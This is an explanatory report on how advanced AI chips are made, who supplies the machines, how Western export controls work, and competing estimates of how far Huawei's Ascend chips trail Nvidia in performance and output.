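# Chipmaking equipment, TSMC and the size of the Western lead over Huawei's AI chips

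## How advanced chips are made and who supplies the machines

An AI chip is a processor built to do the multiplications and additions that make up most of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, huge numbers of them at once. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful ones. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of these, South Korean and American firms supply the memory, and most of the machines in the factories come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. "Western" is shorthand for this group of countries, although three of the five main ones are in Asia.

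China is trying to build the same supply chain at home. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, which are called Ascend. SMIC is China's main advanced foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and CXMT is the country's largest maker of memory chips. The number and quality of the chips each side can get limit how much AI it can train and run. That is why the United States and its allies have used export controls, rules that forbid certain sales abroad without a licence, to slow China down.

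Most of the argument over the size of the Western lead is about manufacturing, which is easiest to understand by following one chip from design to finished package.

### From design to mask

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia describe what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors (the microscopic switches that do the computing) and the wires between them. American companies had 96% of the market for this software, according to *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to the supply chain, which uses industry data from around 2021. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. American firms had 52% of that market, and Arm, a Japanese-owned company based in Britain, had 43%.

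The finished layout goes onto photomasks, also called reticles, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. In the same data, Japan supplied 53% of advanced photomasks, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%.

Nvidia has no chip factories, so the design now goes to a foundry. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover everything a foundry makes, old and new, so they don't mean that SMIC is level with Samsung in advanced chips. TrendForce attributed SMIC's growth that quarter to items such as PC components, networking products and the smaller chips that surround an AI processor.

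Foundries differ in their process node, the generation of manufacturing technology that sets how densely they can pack transistors. Nodes are named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), and a smaller number means a newer, denser process. Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at the most advanced node. Both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Intel and Samsung have few customers for AI processors, and the same report described a shortage of leading-edge capacity.

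### The cycle on the wafer

Chips start as a bar of very pure silicon, which is sliced and polished into wafers, thin discs usually 300 mm across. Chipmakers then repeat a cycle of steps that adds one patterned layer at a time. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer for the Dutch toolmaker ASML, describes the steps in order.

The first step is deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, lead this market. The most demanding version, atomic layer deposition, builds the film one layer of atoms at a time, and the newest nodes depend on it.

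A second machine, the coater/developer or "track", then spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film. Tracks are a Japanese speciality, and Tokyo Electron makes most of them.

Next the wafer enters the lithography machine, or scanner. Light projects a shrunken image of the mask through lenses or off mirrors onto the resist, which changes chemically wherever the light hits it. This step limits how small the transistors can be, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Two kinds of scanner matter for AI chips. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and keep a film of water under the lens to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. Nearly every material, including glass, absorbs light at that wavelength, so EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum. A fab without EUV can still print features finer than one DUV exposure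 allows by splitting a layer into several exposures, a technique called multipatterning, but this takes longer and causes more errors.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. They cost €170 million to €200 million each, or about €350 million for the newest "High-NA" type, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to its annual report, as cited in ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Nikon of Japan is the only other supplier of immersion DUV scanners and had 9% of that market in Lin's data.

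After exposure, the track develops the resist, washing away the parts that the light has weakened and leaving open channels. An etching machine then removes the film underneath those channels, either with reactive gases (dry etching) or in a chemical bath (wet etching). Dry etching cuts finer shapes and is the main method at advanced nodes. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron are the leading suppliers of dry etching machines. Where the layer forms part of a transistor, another machine may fire ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. The polishing step is called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), and an advanced wafer goes through it dozens of times.

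Between steps, inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. KLA, another American company, dominates this business, according to *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (Castellano, 2026). A chip has dozens of layers, and making it takes thousands of steps and often more than three months. If a line had a thousand steps and each ruined one chip in a thousand, nearly two thirds of the chips would be scrap by the end. Engineers therefore need to find faults while the wafers are still in production.

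### Memory and packaging

A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A wafer can hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones. AI processors are close to the maximum die size of about 850 mm², the largest area a scanner can expose at once.

Fetching data from ordinary memory chips across a circuit board is too slow for an AI processor, so most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. China's CXMT is building up its own production.

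Advanced packaging joins the pieces. In the usual arrangement, according to the research group Epoch AI, processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose thousands of fine copper connections carry far more data than a circuit board could. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. Packaging also lets designers get around the 850 mm² limit by putting several dies on one interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell, which customers call one chip, combines two very large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. Manufacturers then mount the package on a base that connects it to the rest of the computer, add a metal lid to carry away heat, and run final tests.

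### The map of suppliers

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* estimates that chipmakers spent $136.2 billion on manufacturing equipment in 2025. ASML, a Dutch company, received $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth. The next largest suppliers, in order, were Applied Materials (US), Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) and KLA (US). Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) counts only the machines that process wafers and puts the 2025 total at $129 billion. Yole expected about $162 billion for 2026.

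The best public breakdown by type of machine comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table shows CSET's figures for world market share in 2024 by the supplier's home country, except for the coater/developer row, which uses a 2025 figure for Tokyo Electron from the equity research firm Envalith.

| Machine | Leading suppliers | Western shares | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
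| Lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 4% of i-line tools, which print older chips |
| Coater/developer | Tokyo Electron | Tokyo Electron alone 91% | no figure |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7% |
| of which atomic layer deposition | no figure | no figure | under 1% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29% | 11% |
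| Polishing (CMP) | Applied Materials | US 60% | almost 11% (2023) |
| Wafer processing for advanced packaging | US and Japanese firms | US 65%, Japan 15% | 7% |

These market shares are based on revenue that the companies report, and they exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own factories. CSET warns that market share lags behind a company's technical ability. The dataset also does not record where each machine went, so a Chinese toolmaker with 7% of the world market could have a much larger share of sales inside China.

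### Why a single supplier gives leverage

No country makes advanced chips alone. *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from ETO, the Georgetown project that maintains a public map of the industry, counts 274 companies in even a simplified version of the chain. Such dependence is normal in world trade and usually harmless, because a buyer who loses one supplier can go to another.

The steps in chipmaking run in series and none is optional, so a factory with every machine except scanners produces no chips. A company that supplies the machines for one step can therefore stop the whole line, even if those machines are a small part of the total cost. If only one or two companies in the world can make them, and their governments agree to forbid the sale, the buyer must go without or develop the machine itself.

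Lithography machines are the hardest to copy because ASML depends on sole suppliers of its own. All its lenses and mirrors come from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 warned investors that if Zeiss ended the relationship, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Many other parts also have a single source, especially in EUV machines, where ASML considers a second supplier uneconomic. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources. Anyone who wants to copy an EUV scanner has to copy the work of these firms too, and then get the parts to work together.

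A high market share alone does not give this kind of power. Japan had 88% of the market for the devices that handle wafers inside a factory, but Lin classes them as relatively simple, and several other countries, including China, already make them. Design software is on paper the tightest chokepoint, at 96% American, but it is easier to move and use than a machine the size of a bus, and many countries, including China, have built substantial chip design industries with it. Ownership of the supplier also matters. The leading maker of dry stripping tools, which remove used resist, is Mattson Technology, a US-based company that Beijing E-Town, a Chinese state-backed investor, bought in 2016.

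China also has some leverage over ASML. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, down from 36.1% the year before, and ASML would lose that revenue under a ban on sales to them. ASML's machines also contain magnets made with rare earth elements, and China restricted exports of some of those elements in 2025. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers.

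### Servicing and parts

Lithography, etching and deposition machines need regular calibration, new consumables, software updates and repairs for as long as they run. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside their customers' factories for this work. Their jobs include replacing worn-out lasers that produce the light in DUV scanners, usually with new ones from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton.

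Scanners need all this attention because they must be precise. A scanner that drifts by a few nanometres still runs, but the layers it prints no longer line up, and the factory finds out when the share of working chips falls. When a scanner is idle, the expensive machines that handle the next steps also sit idle.

In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.76 billion, about 30% of its €9.33 billion revenue, from maintaining and upgrading machines already installed, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Tokyo Electron's equivalent business brought in ¥626 billion in the year to March 2026.

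Chipmaking machines already in China still depend to some degree on their foreign makers, which matters for export controls, though the extent of that dependence is open to dispute. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could keep working on them for another employer. Spare parts and proprietary software are a harder problem.

### Yield, and why big dies are hard

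Some dies on every wafer are defective. The share that works is called the yield, and it depends heavily on die size.

Suppose defects land on a wafer at random, with an average density of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then catches D × A defects on average. It works only if it catches none, and for independent random events the probability of none is:

Y = exp(−D × A)

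If a phone chip has an area of 137 mm² (1.37 cm²) and 70% of the dies work, then D × 1.37 = −ln 0.70, or about 0.357, so the defect density D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An AI processor of 800 mm² (8 cm²) made on the same production line would have a yield of e^(−0.26 × 8), or e^(−2.08), which is about 12%.

The difference is even larger when measured in working chips per wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring waste at the round edge, it has room for about 516 of the phone chips, of which 361 work, or 88 of the AI dies, of which 11 work. A foundry can therefore run a good phone-chip business on a process that is close to hopeless for large AI processors. For the same reason, a reported "70% yield" means very little without the die size.

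One of the two ways to raise a low yield is to reduce defects. Halving the defect density, D, on this line would raise the phone chip's yield only from 70% to 84%, but it would nearly triple the large die's yield, to 35%. That is why years of experience on a process are worth much more to a maker of AI chips than to a maker of small chips.

The other way is to make smaller dies and join them in the package. A 400 mm² die on the original line has a yield of 35%, so one wafer gives about 62 good dies, enough for 31 processors of two dies each. The same wafer gave only 11 processors when each was a single large die. The gain comes entirely from testing the dies before joining them. If the factory paired untested dies, only 12% of the pairs would work, the same yield as the large die. Huawei has moved to smaller dies, from two of about 665 mm² each in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² each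 in its successor, the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since the 950 relies much more on SMIC, while TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

Packaging has its own yield, and a failure at this stage is expensive because it can waste working processors and memory. If a package has ten parts and each is attached correctly 99% of the time, about one package in ten fails.

The formula is a simplification that tends to underestimate how many AI chips are usable. Defects cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than an even spread would. Designers also build in spare computing cores and switch off the broken ones, so a die with a defect can often still be sold. The 12% is best read as the share of flawless dies under one assumption about defects, and the share a company can sell may be a good deal higher.

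### The controls so far

The controls came in several steps, and the rest of the argument refers back to these:

- 2019: The Netherlands began withholding EUV machines from China, and ASML has never delivered one to a Chinese chipmaker. California Insider's *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools* quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, crediting the first Trump administration with starting the restriction.
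- October 2022: The United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced processors and memory. It also limited the help that American citizens and residents may give to advanced Chinese factories, even with machines from other countries.
- 2023: Japan placed 23 categories of equipment under licence in July, among them tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. Its rules formally apply to every destination. The Netherlands began to require licences for the more advanced immersion DUV scanners.
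- December 2024: The United States added more types of chipmaking tool, put HBM under control, and blacklisted more Chinese companies, including Hwatsing, the country's leading maker of polishing machines.

The American measures rely on the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's territory, but this rule also covers goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that relies on such technology. In 2020 Washington used it to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company manufacturing in Taiwan, from making chips for Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories use American tools. The same reasoning can cover a Dutch scanner or a Japanese etching machine, since both rely on some American technology. ASML also does part of its manufacturing in Connecticut and California. A company that defies the rule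 risks fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of its American suppliers.

Washington has so far rarely used this power over allied toolmakers. It has usually tightened its own rules first and given the Dutch and Japanese governments time to follow. One result, as ChinaTalk points out, is that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so.

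American rules on chipmaking equipment have barely changed since December 2024. The second Trump administration has at times leaned towards loosening controls on chips themselves, with disputes about whether to let Nvidia sell China its H20 and then its more powerful H200. In the autumn of 2025 the Commerce Department introduced an Affiliates Rule, which extended the blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. It then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China, and China suspended its rare earth restrictions until the same date. In a report published months before that deadline, ASML said it expected the rule to affect only a limited number of its business partners.

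Europe made smaller changes. In January 2025 the Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection systems to its licence list, and in November 2025 the European Union adopted some of the Dutch controls, so immersion DUV scanners now need a licence to leave any member state. The largest change would come from the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress since April 2026 that would press allies to match American limits on both sales and servicing. On 9 December 2026 it was awaiting a vote that ABC News said could come that week, and the Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

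## The case that the Western lead is large and will last

The computing power a company supplies in a year is the number of chips times the speed of each. Huawei trails Nvidia on both, so its shortfalls multiply. Export controls reduce both by keeping SMIC from buying the machines that print denser chips and by limiting the supply of the HBM that Huawei needs to finish its chips. Nvidia is improving its chips in much the same ways as Huawei, but from a denser process. People who hold this view expect Huawei to improve every year and still not catch up by 2030.

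Epoch AI makes the fullest case in a September 2026 report on Huawei's plans up to 2031. Huawei announced a faster chip schedule that same month. A week later, Somala and Bye (2026) summarised the report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, taking the new schedule into account. Their answer to whether Huawei can close the gap was still "almost certainly not".

### Huawei's share of the 2026 total

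Epoch adds up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. With numbers stored in eight bits (a format called FP8), the H100 reaches 1.98 PFLOPS, or 1.98 million billion arithmetic operations per second. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, reaches about 1 PFLOPS, so it counts as about half an H100. The older 910C can't handle FP8 directly, so Epoch compares it with the H100 at sixteen bits, where it counts as about 0.8 of an H100.

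Epoch's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 1.07 million of them are 950s, in two versions with different memory, and 430,000 are 910Cs. At half an H100 for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C, that comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, mostly the B300 and the newer Rubin, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the totals by the number of chips gives the averages in the middle row:

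| 2026, Epoch AI's central estimates | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26× |

Huawei's output is thus 3.8% of Nvidia's, which Epoch rounds to "less than 4%", or a gap of about 25 times. To match Nvidia with chips of this average speed, Huawei would have to make about 39 million in a year.

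All the Huawei numbers are estimates by outsiders. Epoch estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The result agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Within Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's share could be as high as 6%. If Nvidia's output matched the central estimate, 6% would mean about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or some 2.4 million Ascend chips in the same mix.

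The least certain input is the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch infers from jumps in the revenue of two distributors and calls highly speculative. Leaving out every chip that Epoch attributes to smuggled memory would lower Huawei's share only to about 3%. Huawei's reliance on foreign suppliers for most of the year's HBM matters more. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, and thinks that with Chinese HBM alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

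Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home. The delay fits a shortage, but it is as much evidence of strong demand as of weak supply, so it doesn't show how many chips Huawei makes.

A 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also describes a large gap. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* calls claims that Huawei is catching up with Nvidia incorrect and puts Huawei's output below 1% of its American competitors' computing capacity. This figure is lower than Epoch's partly because it counts only Huawei's newest chips, of which the company reportedly plans 750,000 for the year, and compares them with several American companies combined. By Epoch's measure, 750,000 Ascend 950s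 would equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's output alone.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images instead of production models. They estimated that Huawei's flagship AI site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Their estimate is a useful check because it doesn't depend on guesses about memory supply, but it compares only two sites, and China could spread its chips over many smaller ones.

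### The gap between single chips

Epoch's comparison of individual chips uses FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. TrendForce describes FP4 as trading precision for efficiency. A model with 70 billion parameters (its learned numbers) normally takes 140 GB of memory, at two bytes per parameter, but would need 35 GB in FP4. A chip built for FP4 can also do more operations per second, because multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. The Ascend 950 is twice as fast at FP4 as at FP8.

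In 2026, Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, 6.75 times the 2 PFLOPS of Huawei's 950. Epoch expects the ratio to grow to about 17.5 in 2027, which matches a comparison of the 950 with Nvidia's 35-PFLOPS Rubin.

This projection fits the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025. According to Converge Digest, that roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, with twice the 950's speed, and the 970 for a year later, with twice the 960's speed, or 8 PFLOPS. So the 950 would have remained Huawei's best chip for most of 2027.

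On 17 September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its 960 chips. It now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what was expected. Since the old target was 4 PFLOPS, that suggests about 8. This is close to the average of 7.7 PFLOPS per chip in Huawei's planned cluster, which has 15,488 chips and an advertised speed of 120,000 PFLOPS.

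The next table shows how much the schedule matters. The ratios for the new schedule are simple divisions that assume Huawei delivers on time and the 960DT keeps its original target of 4 PFLOPS.

| Period | Nvidia chip, FP4 PFLOPS | Huawei chip, FP4 PFLOPS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | B300, 13.5 | 950, 2 | 6.75× |
| 2027, Epoch AI's projection | Rubin, 35 | 950, 2 | 17.5× |
| Early 2027, new schedule | Rubin, 35 | 960DT, 4 | about 9× |
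| Late 2027, new schedule | Rubin, 35 | 960PR, about 8 | about 4× |

The 17.5 figure is therefore out of date as a forecast for all of 2027 and at best describes the months before the 960DT goes on sale. The prediction that the gap will widen also looks weaker, at least at FP4, where Huawei could end 2027 closer to Nvidia than it was in 2026.

Holders of this view also measure the lag in years, which Epoch put at three to four through 2030. Epoch expected the Ascend 970, in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already put the 910B and 910C about four years behind the American state of the art, so by these estimates the lag has stayed about the same.

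Under the new schedule, Huawei's lag depends on the number format. If the 960PR delivers 8 PFLOPS in the third quarter of 2027, Huawei will have come close to the B200 in under three years. At FP8, though, the original target for the 960 was 2 PFLOPS, about the speed of the H100. Even if the 960DT meets that target in early 2027, it will be more than four years behind Nvidia.

Somala and Bye knew about the faster schedule and still put Huawei around four years behind in both chip performance and total output. They report that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations instead of fourfold. They describe the new design as a shift towards low-precision formats, which lets the same amount of silicon do more calculations, and they expect it to bring a significant benefit on frontier AI work. The benefit is smaller for jobs that need more precise numbers, including much of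 training.

### Why the same methods do more for Nvidia

A chip designer can add computing power by packing transistors more densely, making each die larger or putting more dies into a package. Gains from these methods multiply, so a company that starts ahead on one of them gets more out of the others.

The controls on lithography machines matter most for transistor density. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million, nearly twice as many. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain about twice SMIC's until 2030, because both foundries are still advancing. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million, while TSMC plans to start producing 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028 and 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029.

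Huawei's original plan was to make the 970 four times as fast as the 950. The move to N+4 provides a factor of only about 1.2, and Epoch expects most of the remaining factor of 3.3 to come from larger dies and packages. Both tend to lower yields, so they make each chip more expensive and could reduce the number Huawei can make.

Nvidia is using larger packages too, and TSMC plans to increase its largest CoWoS package from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Nvidia is also expected to start stacking processor dies vertically with its Feynman generation in 2028, two years before Huawei plans to use its own version, LogicFolding, in an Ascend chip. Two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class silicon would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, nearly four times the 137 million in an unstacked Ascend.

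Comparing Rubin with the 950 gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in speed comes from manufacturing. The 950 has about 800 mm² of processor silicon. If Rubin's two main dies are close to the maximum size, as Blackwell's are, Rubin has about 1,700 mm², or 2.1 times as much. At twice the density, it would have a little over four times as many transistors, but it is 17.5 times as fast at FP4. The remaining factor of about four must come from other things, such as clock speed, power and how much of the chip the designers devote to low-precision arithmetic.

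Some of that remainder also depends on the manufacturing process, because newer transistors use less energy, so a chip can do more with the same power. But part of it is a design choice, and Huawei can change its designs without EUV machines. Epoch expects Huawei to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so a doubling of its planned FP4 speed would have to come from the design or from more silicon. The manufacturing argument therefore strongly supports a lasting gap of two to four times in density, but gives weaker support for any particular ratio in FP4 speed.

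### An earlier estimate and how it has held up

Chris McGuire reached much the same conclusion nine months before Epoch. McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he disputed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking.

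On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a decision based partly on the belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire responded in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei was falling further behind. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps and estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

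McGuire then multiplied these speeds by two sets of guesses about production. In his median scenario, which he took from the high end of public estimates, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high scenario doubled all three numbers. For Nvidia he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and growth of 50% a year. Even in the high scenario, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median scenario it would fall to 1% by 2027.

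The estimates of Huawei's volume available to McGuire now look too low. His high figure for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which he described as double the highest public estimates and four times the American government's estimate of 200,000. Epoch later estimated 800,000 for that year as well, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his two scenarios. If Epoch is right, the government's figure for 2025 was too low by a factor of four, which is a reason to be careful with confident statements about Huawei's production. McGuire's conclusion still holds because he had allowed for an error of that size.

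His figures for 2027 also need updating, since he assumed that all of Huawei's chips that year would be 950s. If the four million chips in his high scenario were all 960s with twice the 950's speed, Huawei's share would be about 4% instead of 2%. Faster chips would stop the decline he predicted, but the gap would stay roughly the same size.

One of his arguments is weaker than the others. He pointed out that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C it replaces, and suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make good chips. He used total processing performance, a measure from the American export rules that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The 950 scores about a third lower on that measure, but it handles FP8 and FP4 directly, which the 910C does not, so it is faster in those formats. The 950's smaller dies may well reflect low yields at SMIC, but they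 aren't evidence that Huawei's designs are getting worse.

McGuire compared only Nvidia and Huawei, and adding other companies would probably widen the gap. He estimated that Google's AI chips in 2025 had about 34% of the computing power of Nvidia's, while Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, might add 12% to Huawei's total.

The gap matters so much, he argues, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves computing power as the main American advantage. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If China's chip production grows more slowly than that, its shortage will get worse even as its factories expand.

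### What the conclusion depends on

Epoch's conclusion depends on Nvidia keeping roughly to its roadmap, on the export controls holding, and on chips' specifications being a fair guide to their performance in use.

Nvidia has already fallen slightly behind its plans. Recent reports put the denser racks for Rubin Ultra, its next chip after Rubin, in 2028, and Nvidia may give the chip much less memory than it first planned because memory is scarce. Epoch's central estimate is that Rubin Ultra will be only slightly faster than Rubin, at 38 PFLOPS, though it might be up to twice as fast. Even if Nvidia stopped improving its chips, it would stay ahead for a while. If Huawei achieves its sevenfold improvement and the figure refers to FP4, the chip two generations after the 950 would reach about 14 PFLOPS, or 40% of Rubin's speed. Nvidia's lead in total output is even safer. In Epoch's optimistic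 scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia makes in 2026.

The assumption about export controls is the weakest. According to RAND, TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND estimates that together they have the computing power of about one million H100s, which is more than Epoch's estimate for the total computing power of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Finished chips are also smuggled into China in large numbers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. For comparison, Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has an AI capacity of no more than 0.286 gigawatts.

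Washington could also choose to give up part of the lead. McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power in Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Nvidia chips, whether smuggled or licensed, would reduce the American lead in the computing power that AI developers can use, which is the lead McGuire cares about, but they would not help Huawei catch up as a manufacturer.

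By December 2026 the direction of American policy was unsettled. Nanos and colleagues thought the United States had begun to escalate its controls and would not return to the earlier status quo. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two days earlier, described a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, but said something in between was more likely. Some supporters of the controls don't expect them to work indefinitely. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop" them.

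McGuire and Epoch both think that specifications overstate how well Huawei's chips perform compared with Nvidia's. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, though its specifications give it about 80% of the processing power. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips fell short by the same proportion, its share of Nvidia's output would drop from 3.8% to 2.9%, but one company's tests of one older chip are weak evidence for that assumption. Epoch blames much of the shortfall on CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, which is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site to help.

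Comparing chips by their rated calculating speed can also make Huawei look worse than it is. When an AI model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The 950DT, the better-equipped version of Huawei's 950, can move half as much data per second as Nvidia's B300, so for that kind of work the gap is closer to two times than to seven. Huawei also links far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which could make up for some of the weakness of each chip, but Epoch considers the evidence from real workloads too limited to assume that this closes the gap.

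## The case that Huawei is close behind or catching up

Huawei's leaders concede that each of their chips is slower than Nvidia's, but argue that customers need a working system and that weaker chips can form a strong one if they are connected well. Huawei plans to work around its lack of EUV machines by stacking circuits. It also has a large home market, where Nvidia now sells very little. On the American side, Jensen Huang has put Huawei about one generation behind and David Sacks one to two years behind, while Epoch AI estimates around four years.

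### What Huawei, Nvidia and the White House have said

In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued that chip packaging and open-source design would let China cope with American restrictions (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). He said Huawei's single chips were behind Nvidia's "by a generation" but that cluster computing, which links many chips together, could make up the difference (Oninvest, *Huawei has found a way to compete in the AI race*).

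Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said much the same on 18 September 2025, when he presented the company's first multi-year chip roadmap. Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) describes his plan to reach similar computing power with clusters of lower-performance chips. A year later, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Xu still said that imported chips were faster and gave guaranteed supply as the advantage of Huawei's. Huawei's leaders have an interest in praising their systems, so their admission that its individual chips are slower is more believable.

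Huang gave his best-known estimate in late May 2025, when he told Bloomberg that Huawei's technology was "probably comparable to an H200", as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Huawei's new CloudMatrix AI cluster competes with Grace Blackwell*. His estimate was generous, because Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, was slower than an H200 both in its specifications and in DeepSeek's tests. In June he told reporters in Paris that Nvidia was "a generation ahead", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says Huawei will take advantage*. The two remarks are consistent, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200.

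By May 2026 Huang was talking more about the market than the chips. He told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). He also said that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026).

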